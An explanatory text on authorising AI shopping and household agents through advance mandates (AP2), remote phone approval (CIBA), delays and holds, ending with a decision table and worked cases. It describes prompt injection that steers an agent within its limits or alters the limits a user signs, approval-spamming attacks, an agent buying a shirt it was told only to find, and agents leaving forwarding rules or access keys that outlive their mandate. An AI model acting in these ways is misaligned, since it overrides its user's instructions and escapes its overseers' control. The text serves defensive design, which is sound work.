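The prompt should show, beside the buttons, whether Ruth can cancel the payment afterwards and for how long. The buttons should name the action, such as "Pay £400" and "Don't pay", because "OK" looks the same on every prompt she has dismissed. The bank must supply the details of the payment and display them on a screen the agent can't operate. If Ruth closes the window or walks away without answering, the agent doesn't pay.

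## Permission given in advance for the principal's absence

A confirmation screen needs someone to answer it. Suppose Ruth leaves for work and wants the assistant to buy a desk lamp as soon as its price falls. Nobody will be at home to confirm, and she may not look at her phone before the price goes up again. She can authorise the purchase before she leaves by signing a mandate.

For a purchase made while Ruth is home, the assistant needs to know that she is there and agrees to it. Once she has gone, it needs to know whether an earlier permission covers the purchase, and whether someone verified at the time that the permission came from her. Signals from the kitchen no longer affect what the assistant may buy, whether it hears a voice like hers at four o'clock or detects that the flat is empty.

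### The two flows of AP2

AP2, the payment protocol with the Trusted Surface, has one procedure for a user who is present and another for a user who has left. Both use a checkout mandate and a payment mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the shop verifies it. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and to whom. It goes to the shop's payment processor and to the credential provider, which is the wallet or payment service that holds Ruth's card. A closed mandate authorises one finished cart at its final price, while an open mandate sets limits that a later cart must meet. Some descriptions, such as PayPal's developer blog, use the older names "cart mandate" for the permission for a finished cart and "intent mandate" for the permission given in advance.

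AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps. If Ruth is present, she approves the finished cart:

1. The assistant fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
2. The assistant writes both closed mandates and passes them to the Trusted Surface.
3. The Trusted Surface shows them to Ruth, checks that it is her, for instance with a fingerprint, and signs them once she agrees.
4. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
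5. The shop compares the checkout mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor verifies that the payment belongs to that cart.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

If Ruth wants to leave, she approves limits instead of a cart:

1. The assistant turns her request into limits and repeats them back to her.
2. The Trusted Surface shows her the limits, checks that it is her, and signs two open mandates. These contain the assistant's public key, and the payment mandate also contains a hash of the checkout mandate.
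3. Ruth leaves.
4. When a suitable offer appears, the assistant fills a cart and the shop signs it.
5. The assistant writes two closed mandates and signs them with its own private key. Each contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
6. The credential provider receives the open and closed payment mandates, verifies the signatures, compares the payment with the limits and issues a token.
7. The shop does the same with the checkout mandates and starts the payment. The processor checks that everything belongs together, and the receipts follow.

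The assistant's key ties the mandate to the assistant. A thief who copies the open mandate can't complete a purchase, because he can't sign the closed one without the key. This protection is weaker against the assistant's own language model if the model can sign anything. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* therefore suggests having ordinary code control the key and check each closed mandate before signing it.

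If the shop can't tell whether the cart is within Ruth's limits, it returns an error called `unresolved_constraint`, and she can then return to approve the finished cart herself. Software that finds a limit it doesn't recognise must treat that limit as violated.

### Whose key signs for the user

AP2 allows two arrangements for the signature on Ruth's side. In the first, an organisation that the shop trusts, such as her bank, issues her a digital credential, which the Trusted Surface uses to sign. In the second, the agent's provider runs the Trusted Surface and signs with its own key after Ruth agrees.

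The company's arrangement is simpler because Ruth doesn't need a credential beforehand. But every shop has to decide which agent companies to trust, and a signed mandate proves only that the company vouches for Ruth's consent. If she later denies having agreed, her dispute is with the same company that signed the mandate. AP2 requires the company to keep the signing key away from the agent, which protects her from a manipulated agent but not from a dishonest or careless company.

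### One purchase and its limits

Suppose Ruth wants one Alto desk lamp, item number L-204, from Brook Lighting. It costs £70 in the morning. She will pay up to £60 in total, and the offer has to come before six that evening.

| Limit | Ruth's mandates | Who checks it before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Item | One lamp, number L-204 | The shop |
| Seller | Brook Lighting | The shop and the credential provider |
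| Price | At most £60 in total | The credential provider |
| Expiry | 18:00 today | The shop and the credential provider |
| Single use | One purchase | The assistant's own software, and the credential provider if it chooses to |

At three o'clock the price of the lamp falls to £54, plus £4 for delivery. The total is £58 and the offer meets every limit, so the assistant buys the lamp. Small changes to the offer show how the limits work.

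| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The shop offers model L-205 for £50 | Refused | The mandate doesn't list that item number |
| The cart also contains a £2 pack of bulbs | Refused | The extra item matches nothing in the mandate |
| A new fee raises the total to £62 | Refused | The total exceeds £60 |
| A new fee raises the total to £59.50 | Accepted | The total is still within £60 |
| The lamp falls to £45 at 18:20 | Refused | The mandate expired at 18:00 |
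| The assistant tries to buy a second lamp at 16:00 | Uncertain | AP2 forbids it, but doesn't require anyone outside the agent to stop it |

The item check is only as reliable as the shop. AP2 compares item numbers, and the shop both assigns the numbers and performs the check. The credential provider sees the payee and the amount, so it wouldn't notice if Brook Lighting put a cheaper lamp in the box. The signed cart would help Ruth complain afterwards, but it wouldn't stop the sale.

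An added fee is allowed as long as the total stays within the cap. Ruth can limit such fees by setting the cap just above the price she expects, but if she sets it too low, a small delivery charge will block the lamp purchase. The cap is in the payment mandate, so the shop normally doesn't learn how much she would have paid. However, AP2 lets a shop act as its own payment processor, and such a shop might see the cap.

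The cap also needs an unambiguous unit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples gives 100.50. If the Trusted Surface writes £60 as 6000 pence and another program reads the number as pounds, the cap becomes £6,000. Every implementer should test the check with amounts just above and below the limit.

AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task. Its sample mandate, for a pair of trainers with a $200 price cap, lasts one hour. Ruth's has to last nine hours because nobody knows when the price will fall. A separate limit can restrict the payment date. Without it, the assistant might accept an offer at 17:55 that lets the shop take the money next month.

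### How to prevent a second purchase

If the shop turns down the first order because the lamp has sold out, it returns a signed receipt with an error, and the assistant may try again. If the connection fails and no receipt arrives, the assistant can't tell whether the order went through. AP2 forbids it from using the mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the earlier attempt. Ruth might miss the offer as a result, but that is better than paying for two lamps.

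A manipulated assistant could ignore this rule and sign two closed mandates at once. AP2 relies on the language model, the non-deterministic part of the agent, to prevent this, though the model must be unable to alter the receipts. Ordinary code that checks each closed mandate before signing is only one suggested way to enforce the rule. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates but don't have to. Relying on the model is a weak point because the protocol otherwise treats every agent as a possible attacker.

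The credential provider is in the best position to stop a mandate from being used twice, because both payments pass through it even if they go to different shops. It can keep a list of open mandates and mark each one as used when it issues the token. It has to look up and mark the mandate in a single step, or two requests that arrive together could both pass.

Repeated purchases need a count and a total. AP2 lets a mandate set how often the agent may pay, how many times, and how much it may spend altogether. A payment passes the budget check only if

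this payment + all earlier payments ≤ budget

Suppose Ruth allows twelve weekly grocery orders of up to £60 each, with a total budget of £500. The budget reduces the most she can lose from £720 (12 × £60) to £500, provided that one party counts all the payments. If the mandate permits cards from two providers and each sees only its own payments, the agent could spend £500 with each, so Ruth should name a single card.

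### Verifiable Intent, the IETF draft and FIDO

AP2 may change, because its development has moved to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys. In April 2026, the alliance announced work on authentication and payments for agents, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. Representatives of CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a new group on authentication, while representatives of Mastercard and Visa chair an existing group on payments.

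Google gave AP2 to the payments group, and Mastercard gave it a framework called Verifiable Intent. The FIDO Alliance describes Verifiable Intent as a way for users to authorise and control what agents do for them. Mastercard developed it with Google to work with AP2, so a shop doesn't have to choose between them. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* calls both contributions a foundation that the group will evaluate and develop further, which suggests that neither is a finished FIDO standard.

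Liu, Zhu and Krishnan (2026), in *Agent Operation Authorization*, propose a more general design that could cover any operation an agent performs. They submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It works as follows:

1. The user gives the agent an instruction, such as "Add something cheap to cart on Nov 11 night".
2. The agent turns the instruction into a rule that software can enforce, such as a maximum of $50.
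3. It sends the rule to an authorisation server, which shows the user a description of the operation.
4. If the user confirms, the server issues a signed token. The token contains the text that the user saw, the time of the confirmation and a reference to the rule.
5. The agent presents the token to the service, which enforces the rule.

The record of the displayed text would help in a dispute because it shows how the agent interpreted "something cheap". It could also reveal a mismatch between the text and the rule. In the draft's example, the user confirms that the agent may add items under $50 to a cart during a promotion, but the sample rule checks only the amount, so a service that applied that rule alone would also let the agent buy the items. The sample is surely simplified, but a real system needs to generate the text and the rule from the same data. AP2 makes such a mismatch less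 likely by having the Trusted Surface display the mandate's own contents.

A thief who copied AP2's open mandate could not use it without the agent's private key, whereas Liu and colleagues' token follows the rules for bearer tokens, which normally work for whoever presents them. In their example, the authorisation server belongs to the online shop, so the shop's side signs the evidence that the customer agreed.

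The IETF draft covers agents that transfer authority to other agents when handing them work, which the current version of AP2 does not. The second agent may receive only part of the first one's authority, and the authorisation server must approve each transfer. The draft is a working document, not a standard, and its February 2026 version was due to expire on 31 August 2026.

### What a valid signature leaves open

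Limits work only if software can check them. AP2's documentation describes a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. Software can easily enforce the price, but AP2 defines no limit for "close to the main stage". The agent can list the acceptable seating blocks, if it knows them, or leave the phrase out, in which case two seats at the back would satisfy the mandate.

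Ordinary words can cause the same trouble. Liu and colleagues mention that a system might define "night" as midnight to six in the morning, but their example token for the same instruction is valid from 10:35 to 23:59, so the two periods don't overlap. A user can correct such an error before signing only if they read the exact times rather than just "Nov 11 night".

Circumstances may change after Ruth signs the mandate. If her sister gives her a lamp at lunch, the mandate stays valid and the assistant will still buy another at three. The assistant can't be expected to know about the gift. A short expiry limits how long the assistant can act on an outdated wish, and a notice before it buys would give Ruth a chance to cancel, if she sees it in time.

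An attacker can also manipulate the agent within its limits. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection (hostile instructions in text that an agent reads) and relies on the limits to contain the damage. If Ruth's mandate allowed any of five lamps from any of three shops, a hostile product page could steer the assistant to the worst lamp at the highest permitted price, though she would lose at most £60. A mandate for one lamp from one shop would leave the attacker almost nothing to choose.

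The assistant also writes the limits that Ruth signs, so the manipulation can happen before she leaves. An instruction hidden on a web page might add a second shop to the list or raise the cap to £600, and her signature would still be valid. Ruth is the only check at this stage, so the screen should highlight anything she didn't ask for.

### Records that don't link a charge to a task

Accurate records may not settle a dispute. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (The Conversation, republished by Fortune), Luitel (2026) imagines someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop can show that the order came through the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

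The customer might have approved the agent's standing access to the shop weeks earlier. The shop accepted a valid token but had no information about the instruction. Luitel therefore recommends five requirements. AP2 meets a good part of each, and the third column shows what it leaves unmet.

| Luitel's requirement | What AP2 provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A link between the account, the agent and the task | A signed mandate with the agent's public key | The user's original words |
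| Limits for the particular task | Limits on item, seller, price and time | Wishes that software can't check |
| A link across the whole transaction | Hashes that connect the mandates, cart and receipts | Records of what the agent did before it filled the cart |
| A check before each action | Checks by the shop and the payment services | Shops that don't support AP2 |
| Records that reveal later changes | Signatures on mandates and receipts | How long companies keep them and how a user gets them |

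Luitel proposes attaching a random task number to every request and including it in each company's records. An investigator could use the number to find all the records of one task, but it would give no permission by itself. The agent's provider would keep the original request with the limits the user approved. Companies could also use the number to track people across services, so Luitel suggests making it short-lived and showing it only to the companies involved.

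A shop that insisted on a mandate would have stopped the shirt order, because a customer who asked the agent only to search would not have signed a permission to buy. But the same agent may be able to use a saved card or an open account instead. Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates*, which describes how to use AP2 within a wider shopping protocol, makes the mandates active only if both the shop and the agent's platform support them. If Ruth's assistant has a mandate for one lamp but also a stored password for the whole shop, the mandate effectively doesn't limit what it can buy or how much it can spend, so she has to remove the password as well.

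Luitel's case is hypothetical, and he gives no figures on how common such disputes are. His argument is about what each company can prove, so it doesn't depend on the number of disputes. AP2 provides evidence but leaves card networks, banks and courts to decide who bears the loss.

### The AI AGENT Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) would make some of these records compulsory. Its official record shows that Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026 and that the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A bill at that stage imposes no duties.

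Under a proposal described by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), large platforms would have to let users delegate their access to agents and make it technically possible for registered agents to work on them. Agents would owe their users duties on data use, privacy and cybersecurity that users couldn't waive. The Federal Trade Commission would register the companies that provide the agents.

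The bill calls such an agent a "custodial user agent". According to Luitel, the agent's authority must be transparent, documented, limited and revocable, and the agent must generally keep real-time records of what it does. NIST would have to find or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. But Luitel points out that the bill doesn't expressly require evidence that connects different companies' records, so the customer with the shirt might still be unable to prove her case.

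Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* noted that the technical prerequisites for the June discussion draft, including privacy and security protections, were also not yet in place. The draft covered platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers and defined agents by their dealings with those platforms, so an agent that bought a lamp from a small shop might fall outside the rules.

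NIST has begun related work, but Luitel explains that NIST's draft concept paper of February 2026 covers agents that operate inside organisations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. From the shop's point of view, Ruth's assistant would come from such a source.

### Mandates for email, files and code

According to AP2's documentation, its model could apply beyond payments, and others can define new kinds of mandate. Advance permission is needed for more than shopping. In a report from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility. They warn that the practices behind the ten principles vary considerably in maturity.

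A mandate for other work needs the same elements as the one for the lamp. The following values are suggestions for tasks Ruth might leave with the agent for an afternoon.

| | Email | Files | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Reply to one address in one conversation | Rename and move files in one folder | Change one branch, a separate working copy of the project |
| Excluded | New recipients, attachments, forwarding | Deleting, sharing | Merging into the main version, releasing to users |
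| Budget | Three messages | 300 files | Two hours of computing time and £10 |
| Expiry | 17:00 today | 17:00 today | 17:00 today |
| Way back | A ten-minute delay before each message leaves | A log of every old name and place | Discarding the branch |

Something outside the agent has to enforce these limits, as the shop and the credential provider do for a purchase. This could be the mail server for email, the storage service for files, and the service that hosts the project for code. If none of them can check a mandate, a gateway such as aiAuthZ can, provided the agent can't bypass it.

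Email is the hardest of the three. A server can check that a message goes to the right address, but it can't reliably tell whether the message promises Ruth's money or insults her landlord. Nobody can take back a sent message. Ruth might therefore allow the assistant to send only a fixed text, such as a notice that she will answer tomorrow, and have it save everything else as a draft.

Files are easier as long as the assistant can't delete or share them. If it moves 300 files into the wrong folders, they can be moved back in minutes using a log. But sharing even one file with the wrong person may be irreversible, because that person can keep a copy after Ruth withdraws the link.

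Running code can have effects that Ruth can't undo by throwing away the branch. A test might send emails, delete database records or upload a password. The mandate should let the assistant run code only in an isolated environment, without real passwords and with no network access beyond what the task needs.

The less reversible an action is, the narrower its mandate should be, and some actions shouldn't have one at all. If the assistant reaches a step that the mandate doesn't cover, it has to ask Ruth, wait or refuse. It must not treat permission for a similar step as permission for this one.

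### Revocation and credentials that outlive the session

Ruth should be able to withdraw a mandate before it expires. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let the user manage active mandates and notify the user of its actions, but leaves management through an outside Trusted Surface to others. A cancellation sent only to the agent works only if the agent obeys it. If an attacker has taken control of the agent, Ruth needs to cancel the mandate directly with the credential provider or the mail server.

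Services can learn of a cancellation in two ways. They can check a central list before every action, so that a cancellation takes effect at once, but then all work stops when the list is unavailable. Or they can accept short-lived tokens that the agent has to renew, and refuse the renewal once Ruth has cancelled. With five-minute tokens, the agent could continue for up to five minutes and, at one email a second, send 300 emails, so the limit of three messages still matters after the cancellation.

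Cancelling a mandate can require weaker evidence than granting one. If the lodger cancels the order for the lamp, Ruth loses a bargain, which is less harmful than being unable to stop a runaway agent because her fingerprint didn't register. The exception is a payment that does harm if missed, such as the rent. The system can pause that mandate on weak evidence, notify Ruth on her phone and let her restore it with a full check.

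A mandate's expiry also has to apply to the credentials that the agent obtains with it. Suppose the mandate for Ruth's files ends at 17:00, and at 16:59 the storage service issues the agent a token that is valid for an hour. Unless the service also checks the mandate, the agent can work until 17:59. The token should instead end at the earlier of two times:

token expiry = min(time of issue + normal lifetime, mandate expiry)

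The same limit has to apply to any refresh token, which an agent can exchange for new access tokens, and to any authority the agent passes to another agent.

An agent can also set up things that keep working without it, such as a rule that forwards Ruth's mail, a public link to a folder, a scheduled program or a new access key for the code project. Once created, none of these needs the original token, so they all keep working after it expires. The simplest protection is to forbid the agent to create them. If a task requires one, the service should record it under the mandate's number and give it the same expiry as the mandate. When the mandate ends, software outside the agent can remove everything recorded under it and tell Ruth about anything it couldn't remove.

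## When to ask remotely, wait or refuse

Ruth is at work when a voice in the kitchen asks the assistant to make a payment that no mandate covers. The assistant can ask her on her phone, wait until she comes home, or refuse. It faces the same choice when signals conflict, such as when the voice sounds like hers but her phone is on a train.

### Asking through the phone

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard for getting someone's permission on a different device from the one that needs it. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give the example of a customer who approves a payment at a shop's terminal on a smartphone. If Ruth's bank supported CIBA, a request would work like this:

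1. The assistant's software proves its own identity to the bank's approval server and sends the request. It names Ruth with exactly one identifier, such as her account number, and states what access it wants. It can add a short binding message and a preferred time limit.
2. The server checks the request and immediately returns a request number and a lifetime in seconds.
3. The server contacts Ruth's phone, for instance through the bank's app. She authenticates there and approves or declines.
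4. The assistant gets the result. Depending on how the bank registered it, it asks the server at intervals, waits for a message that a result is ready, or receives the result directly.

| Result | Meaning | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| An access token | Ruth authenticated and approved | Carry out the approved action once |
| `authorization_pending` | There is no decision yet | Keep waiting |
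| `access_denied` | Ruth declined | Stop, and not repeat the request |
| `expired_token` | The time ran out | Treat it as no answer and not act |

A server that normally sends results to the assistant doesn't have to report that a request has expired. The assistant must therefore time the request itself, and must not treat the lack of a refusal as approval.

The time limit can be short. The sample response in the standard allows 120 seconds, and a server may ignore a request for longer. Ping Identity's documentation for its sign-in product, *PingFederate Server*, says the server accepts a requested limit only if it is shorter than its own. With a two-minute limit, Ruth would miss most requests, although Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a vendor's article on using CIBA with agents, suggests that people can approve a share purchase whenever they have a moment.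 The assistant could send her an ordinary message first and start the approval request only when she opens it.

Auth0 also claims that a compromised agent can't take sensitive actions without explicit human approval. This is true only if the bank enforces the approval and Ruth can see what she is approving. In CIBA, the software that makes the request also writes the binding message, so a manipulated assistant could label a payment to a stranger "electricity". CIBA allows additional fields, so the bank can receive the payee and amount as data and show Ruth those instead of the message.

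### What the binding message ties together

The binding message appears on both devices so the person can check that the prompt on the phone belongs to the request in front of them. The standard's example is `W4SCT`. Ruth would compare the code on the kitchen screen with the one on her phone and approve only if they matched.

The message has little room for a description. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs* sets a limit of 8 characters, and PingFederate allows 20. "Pay Daniel Reyes £400" has 21 characters, which is too long for either. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity service, makes the message mandatory in one of its profiles and requires it to include a readable statement of purpose. Such a statement is more useful to someone who didn't see the request begin.

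A matching code doesn't help Ruth when she's at work, because she can't see the kitchen screen. She has to judge the request by its details and by whether she expected it.

### What a tap, a number and a fingerprint add

NIST describes sending a secret to someone's phone as a way to verify possession of the phone. If the lodger has Ruth's unlocked phone and the prompt needs only a tap, he can approve his own request.

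Microsoft's Authenticator app uses number matching for approvals. The screen where the sign-in began shows a number, and the person has to type it into the phone. This links the approver to that screen, or at least to someone who can read them the number. Typing is safer than comparing, because people may approve without looking at both numbers. NIST's current guidelines no longer accept comparison alone, according to its *Change Log*. With CIBA's binding message, the person is only asked to compare.

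| Check on the phone | The lodger has Ruth's unlocked phone in the kitchen | A stranger sends her requests at night | A caller posing as the bank persuades her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap | He can approve | She may approve by accident | She approves |
| Number from the other screen | He can read it and approve | She doesn't know the number | The caller tells her the number |
| Face or fingerprint | It stops him, unless his is enrolled | An accident is less likely | She approves |

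For remote approval, the bank should show the payment details and then require a face or fingerprint check. Number matching is useful mainly when Ruth is at the speaker.

Microsoft doesn't ask for a matching number when someone signs in to one of its mobile apps on the phone that holds Authenticator; a yes or no is enough. Microsoft sees no added risk in this because the prompt appears only on the device that started the sign-in, but that reasoning fails if an agent operates the phone.

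### How attackers misuse approval requests

*Best Current Practice for Security of Cross-Device Flows* (Kasselman, Fett and Skokan), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force in August 2026, describes attacks in which the phone and its owner are genuine but the request isn't. In one example, an attacker sends payment requests to a long list of bank customers, and a small percentage approve. In another, requests wake a sleeping network administrator, who accidentally approves one while trying to stop the notifications. In a third, an attacker poses as the bank's help desk and triggers several payments for the customer to decline. Once the customer trusts the caller, they approve a final transfer to a supposedly safe account.

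These examples don't include success rates, but they show why the assistant shouldn't repeat a request until the person approves it. Someone who receives five identical prompts can't tell whether they come from a persistent assistant or an attacker.

The guide recommends checking that the two devices are close together, if possible. That would stop a distant attacker, but it would also stop Ruth from approving anything from work. For remote approval, the bank has to rely on other measures:

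- It accepts requests only from devices that Ruth has registered.
- It limits how many requests can reach her in an hour.
- The prompt explains who is asking and why, and makes "decline" at least as easy to press as "approve".
- The resulting token is narrow and expires soon.

Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of requests doesn't stop a single well-aimed one, and that even a trained user may be unable to tell a good deception from a real request. Context can also fail to show who made a request. Microsoft can show the name of the requesting application and an approximate location, but a request from the kitchen speaker comes from Ruth's address whether she or the lodger made it.

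CIBA offers an optional user code, a secret that the person must supply before the server contacts their phone. The code prevents unsolicited prompts, but the requesting software isn't allowed to store it, so the assistant couldn't use it while Ruth was out.

### Delay as a safeguard

A delay gives the real owner time to notice a false approval and cancel it. Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone* describes such a system, meant for a thief who has both the phone and its passcode. Away from familiar places such as home and work, the iPhone applies two kinds of rule:

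- For actions such as using saved passwords or erasing the phone, it requires a face or fingerprint check and won't accept the passcode instead.
- For critical changes, such as a new account password or another enrolled face, it requires a face or fingerprint check, a wait of one hour, and then another check.

The owner can use the hour to mark the phone as lost. A thief who forces the owner to pass the first check also has to keep them there, or bring them back, for the second.

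At a familiar location, the passcode works as usual, and a delay may end early when the phone arrives at one. This makes sense against a street thief but doesn't protect Ruth from the lodger, who would use her phone at home. She should choose Apple's setting that applies the extra checks everywhere. Even then, Apple says the passcode still works for Apple Pay purchases.

An agent could use the same pattern for changes that weaken later checks, such as a new approval phone, a higher spending limit or a new emergency contact. It should announce the change on every device Ruth has registered, because otherwise the delay would only postpone a theft. She should be able to cancel the change from any of those devices, and the agent should require a second check when the wait ends.

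### Drafting, reserving and holding

While it waits, the assistant can often do part of the work that Ruth can undo, such as drafting an email, preparing a transfer without sending it, or reserving a table. Such a step is safe only if it costs little, reveals nothing private, and Ruth can undo it without anyone else's consent. A draft in a shared folder isn't safe because other people can read it.

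A hold also has to end safely if Ruth doesn't answer. A reserved room, for example, should become available again. A free trial that turns into a paid subscription is not a hold, because her silence would commit her to paying.

Reversible steps still need some authority. When Ruth sets up the assistant, she can approve a short list of steps it may take without asking, such as making free reservations, writing drafts and closing the water valve. The list doesn't permit a purchase or deletion that might follow.

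### What withholding costs

AWS's guidance for agents, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, recommends a time limit for every approval and a second reviewer when the first is unavailable. If nobody responds, the usual fallback is to block the action. That is sensible for most payments, but blocking can also cause harm, such as a late fee on the rent.

A false reject can also lock out the rightful owner. In *How do I turn off Stolen Device Protection*, a thread on Apple's support forum, Basem2245 (2025) asked what to do when Face ID had stopped working. Another user replied that the camera needed repair and that there was no way around the protection, because thieves could use a workaround too. That is right about thieves, but it leaves the owner stuck until the repair. An agent's owner can avoid this by setting up a second, equally strong check beforehand.

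In an emergency, refusing to act can be the most dangerous choice. If a voice in the kitchen says that Ruth has collapsed, the assistant should call an ambulance whoever is speaking. An unnecessary call wastes a crew's time, but Ruth might die if the assistant refuses to make a necessary one. The emergency justifies only actions that reduce the danger, though. If the same voice asks for 400 pounds for hospital fees, the assistant should refuse, however urgent it sounds.

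Attackers invent emergencies because urgency discourages checking, as when an impostor got the agent Ash to email a false accusation to its mailing list. AWS warns against letting a language model assess risk from the same untrusted content as the request, since that content could mislead it into rating the risk as low. An agent should likewise take evidence of a deadline or emergency from a separate source, such as an airline's booking system or a water sensor, not from the message that asks it to act.

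### Refusals that strand the user

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that a correct refusal can still fail the person it protects. In its example, an assistant pays a holding deposit on a flat for a tenant, who loses the money if the application isn't completed. The letting agency's agent then demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric ID, far more than the tenant has permitted, and a security monitor ends the process. The tenant's data are safe, but the tenant loses the deposit and gets only a generic error message. A person handling the application could have negotiated, complained, or accepted the loss of privacy to save the deposit.

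Bhatia and Neuman propose judging an action's risk mainly by whether it can be undone. Each permission with real-world effects should also carry its remedy, such as cancelling a pending charge, so that it remains available when another company's agent takes over. If stopping would cause a permanent loss, the user should first get a short summary of what is complete, undone, pending and irreversible, and choose which loss to accept.

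This is a position paper without experiments, so its proposals have to be tested against cases. The most useful proposal is the summary, which would help Ruth after any refusal. But in the rental example, it could also help an attacker. An agent that waits until the tenant has paid and then demands too much data forces the tenant to choose between losing the deposit and handing over the documents. The summary should therefore make clear that the demand is excessive and suggest another option, such as contacting a person at the agency.

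The monitor in the example also stops more than it needs to. It could block only the documents and leave the application open while the tenant objects. Better still, the assistant could ask before paying which documents the agency requires. Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that no remedy attached to the permission would return the deposit.

Besides whether an action can be undone, the agent has to consider how much could be lost. A non-refundable £2 bus ticket is a trivial loss, but a burglar may already have been inside by the time a door is locked again. The agent also has to consider whether the effects of doing nothing can be undone, since the halt itself cost the tenant the deposit.

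Bhatia and Neuman also warn that easy recovery might tempt developers to weaken the checks before an action. They haven't measured this effect, and researchers still dispute a similar one in road safety. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that every recovery should permanently lower the reputation of the agent that caused it. But the penalty should exclude planned releases, because an assistant that gives up a reserved seat after Ruth declines the flight has done its job.

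These proposals don't cover cases where the user is asleep or offline. For those cases, the system needs a rule, set in advance, for which loss to accept.

### A decision table

The table applies when no mandate covers the action and someone with authority might still agree to it. If Ruth has said no, or if only the lodger wants the action, the assistant refuses. An action is urgent if waiting until Ruth is next likely to be free would cause a real loss.

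| Can Ruth undo it cheaply? | Is it urgent? | Can she answer in time? | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | Prepares the step and asks |
| Yes | No | No | Prepares the step and waits |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Asks at once, and acts meanwhile if the step is on her standing list |
| Yes | Yes | No | Acts if the step is on her list, then tells her |
| No | No | Yes | Asks for a strong check on the exact details |
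| No | No | No | Waits |
| No | Yes | Yes | Asks at once and holds whatever it can |
| No | Yes | No | Takes only protective steps on her list, tries a second person with authority, and otherwise lets the deadline pass |

Silence is not consent in any row. If a request expires, a message goes unread or a call goes unanswered, the assistant's permissions stay the same. Silence isn't a refusal either, so the assistant may ask again once something has changed. When it waits or refuses, it should tell Ruth what it has done, what is still open, when any deadline falls and how she can proceed.

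### A fare that expires at six

Ruth has asked the assistant to look for flights to Lisbon, but not to book one. At 17:40 it finds a non-refundable ticket for £180, and the airline's system shows that the fare ends at 18:00. Ruth is in a meeting.

If the airline offers a free hold, the assistant reserves the seat and the deadline is no longer urgent. If not, it sends her one message with the date, airports, price and deadline, which she can open to start the approval. If it sent two-minute approval requests instead, it would need ten to cover the 20 minutes. That many would look like an attack, and she might approve one just to stop them.

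If she hasn't answered by six, the assistant doesn't buy the ticket. The fare might be £60 higher tomorrow, but an unwanted ticket would cost her £180. If this happens often, she can sign a mandate for the next trip.

### A request to delete files

The assistant receives a request from Ruth's account to delete 4,000 family photos to free up space. But the request comes from a new device, and there is no sign on Ruth's phone that she wrote it. The drive is half empty, so waiting would do no harm.

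The assistant leaves the photos where they are and sends a request to her registered phone, showing the number of files, the folder and a few examples. If she passes a fingerprint check and confirms, the assistant moves the photos to a recovery folder that it can't empty.

If the drive were nearly full, the assistant might move the photos to a recovery folder before Ruth answered, if her standing list allowed it. But many recovery folders delete their contents after a set time, such as 30 days. If Ruth never saw the question, the photos would be deleted without her permission. The assistant has to switch off the timer or put the photos back before it runs out.

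### A water leak at three in the morning

A sensor under the kitchen sink detects water, and the meter shows a steady flow of ten litres a minute. Ruth is asleep with her phone on silent. If nobody acts until seven, 2,400 litres will run into the kitchen and the flat below.

The assistant closes the main valve at once. Ruth can open it again in seconds, and a false alarm would leave the household without water for only a few hours. The sensor alone would justify closing the valve, unless the same pipe supplies fire sprinklers or medical equipment. The assistant should know from its set-up whether it does.

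It then sounds an alarm in the flat and calls Ruth. The lodger can't authorise payments, but he can check the sink and wake her. The alarm on her phone should have a button to silence it but none to approve anything, because someone who has just woken up may press whatever stops the noise.

If the valve stops the water, the plumber can wait until Ruth is awake. If it doesn't, the assistant calls the building's emergency number and the second contact she has chosen. It doesn't unlock the door for someone who claims to be a plumber, because the lodger can let in a person he has spoken to. Ruth, or her second contact if authorised to spend, must approve an emergency plumber's fee unless it falls within a limit Ruth set beforehand.

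## How to test a presence check

Asking Ruth for a fingerprint before a payment protects her only if the fingerprint check rejects other people and the payment tool waits for its result. Someone has to test both before the household relies on them. The test has six steps:

1. List the actions the assistant can take, and what the household loses if the assistant wrongly carries out or wrongly refuses each one.
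2. Name the attackers that the check has to withstand.
3. Fix the highest acceptable rates of false accepts and false rejects for each action.
4. Test each signal alone against each attacker.
5. Test the whole path from the request to the executed action.
6. Monitor the system in use, and test it again after changes.

The tester should set the acceptable rates before seeing results, because someone who has just measured a false-accept rate of 3% may find reasons why 3% is good enough. The limit on false accepts depends on the possible loss and the attacker. With the invented figures for Ruth's $2,000 transfer, a single passkey check needed a false-accept rate below about 1 in 450. The limit on false rejects depends on how often people use the check. At a rate of 5%, someone who makes two payments a week is wrongly refused about five times a year, while someone who makes ten requests a day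 is wrongly refused about every other day.

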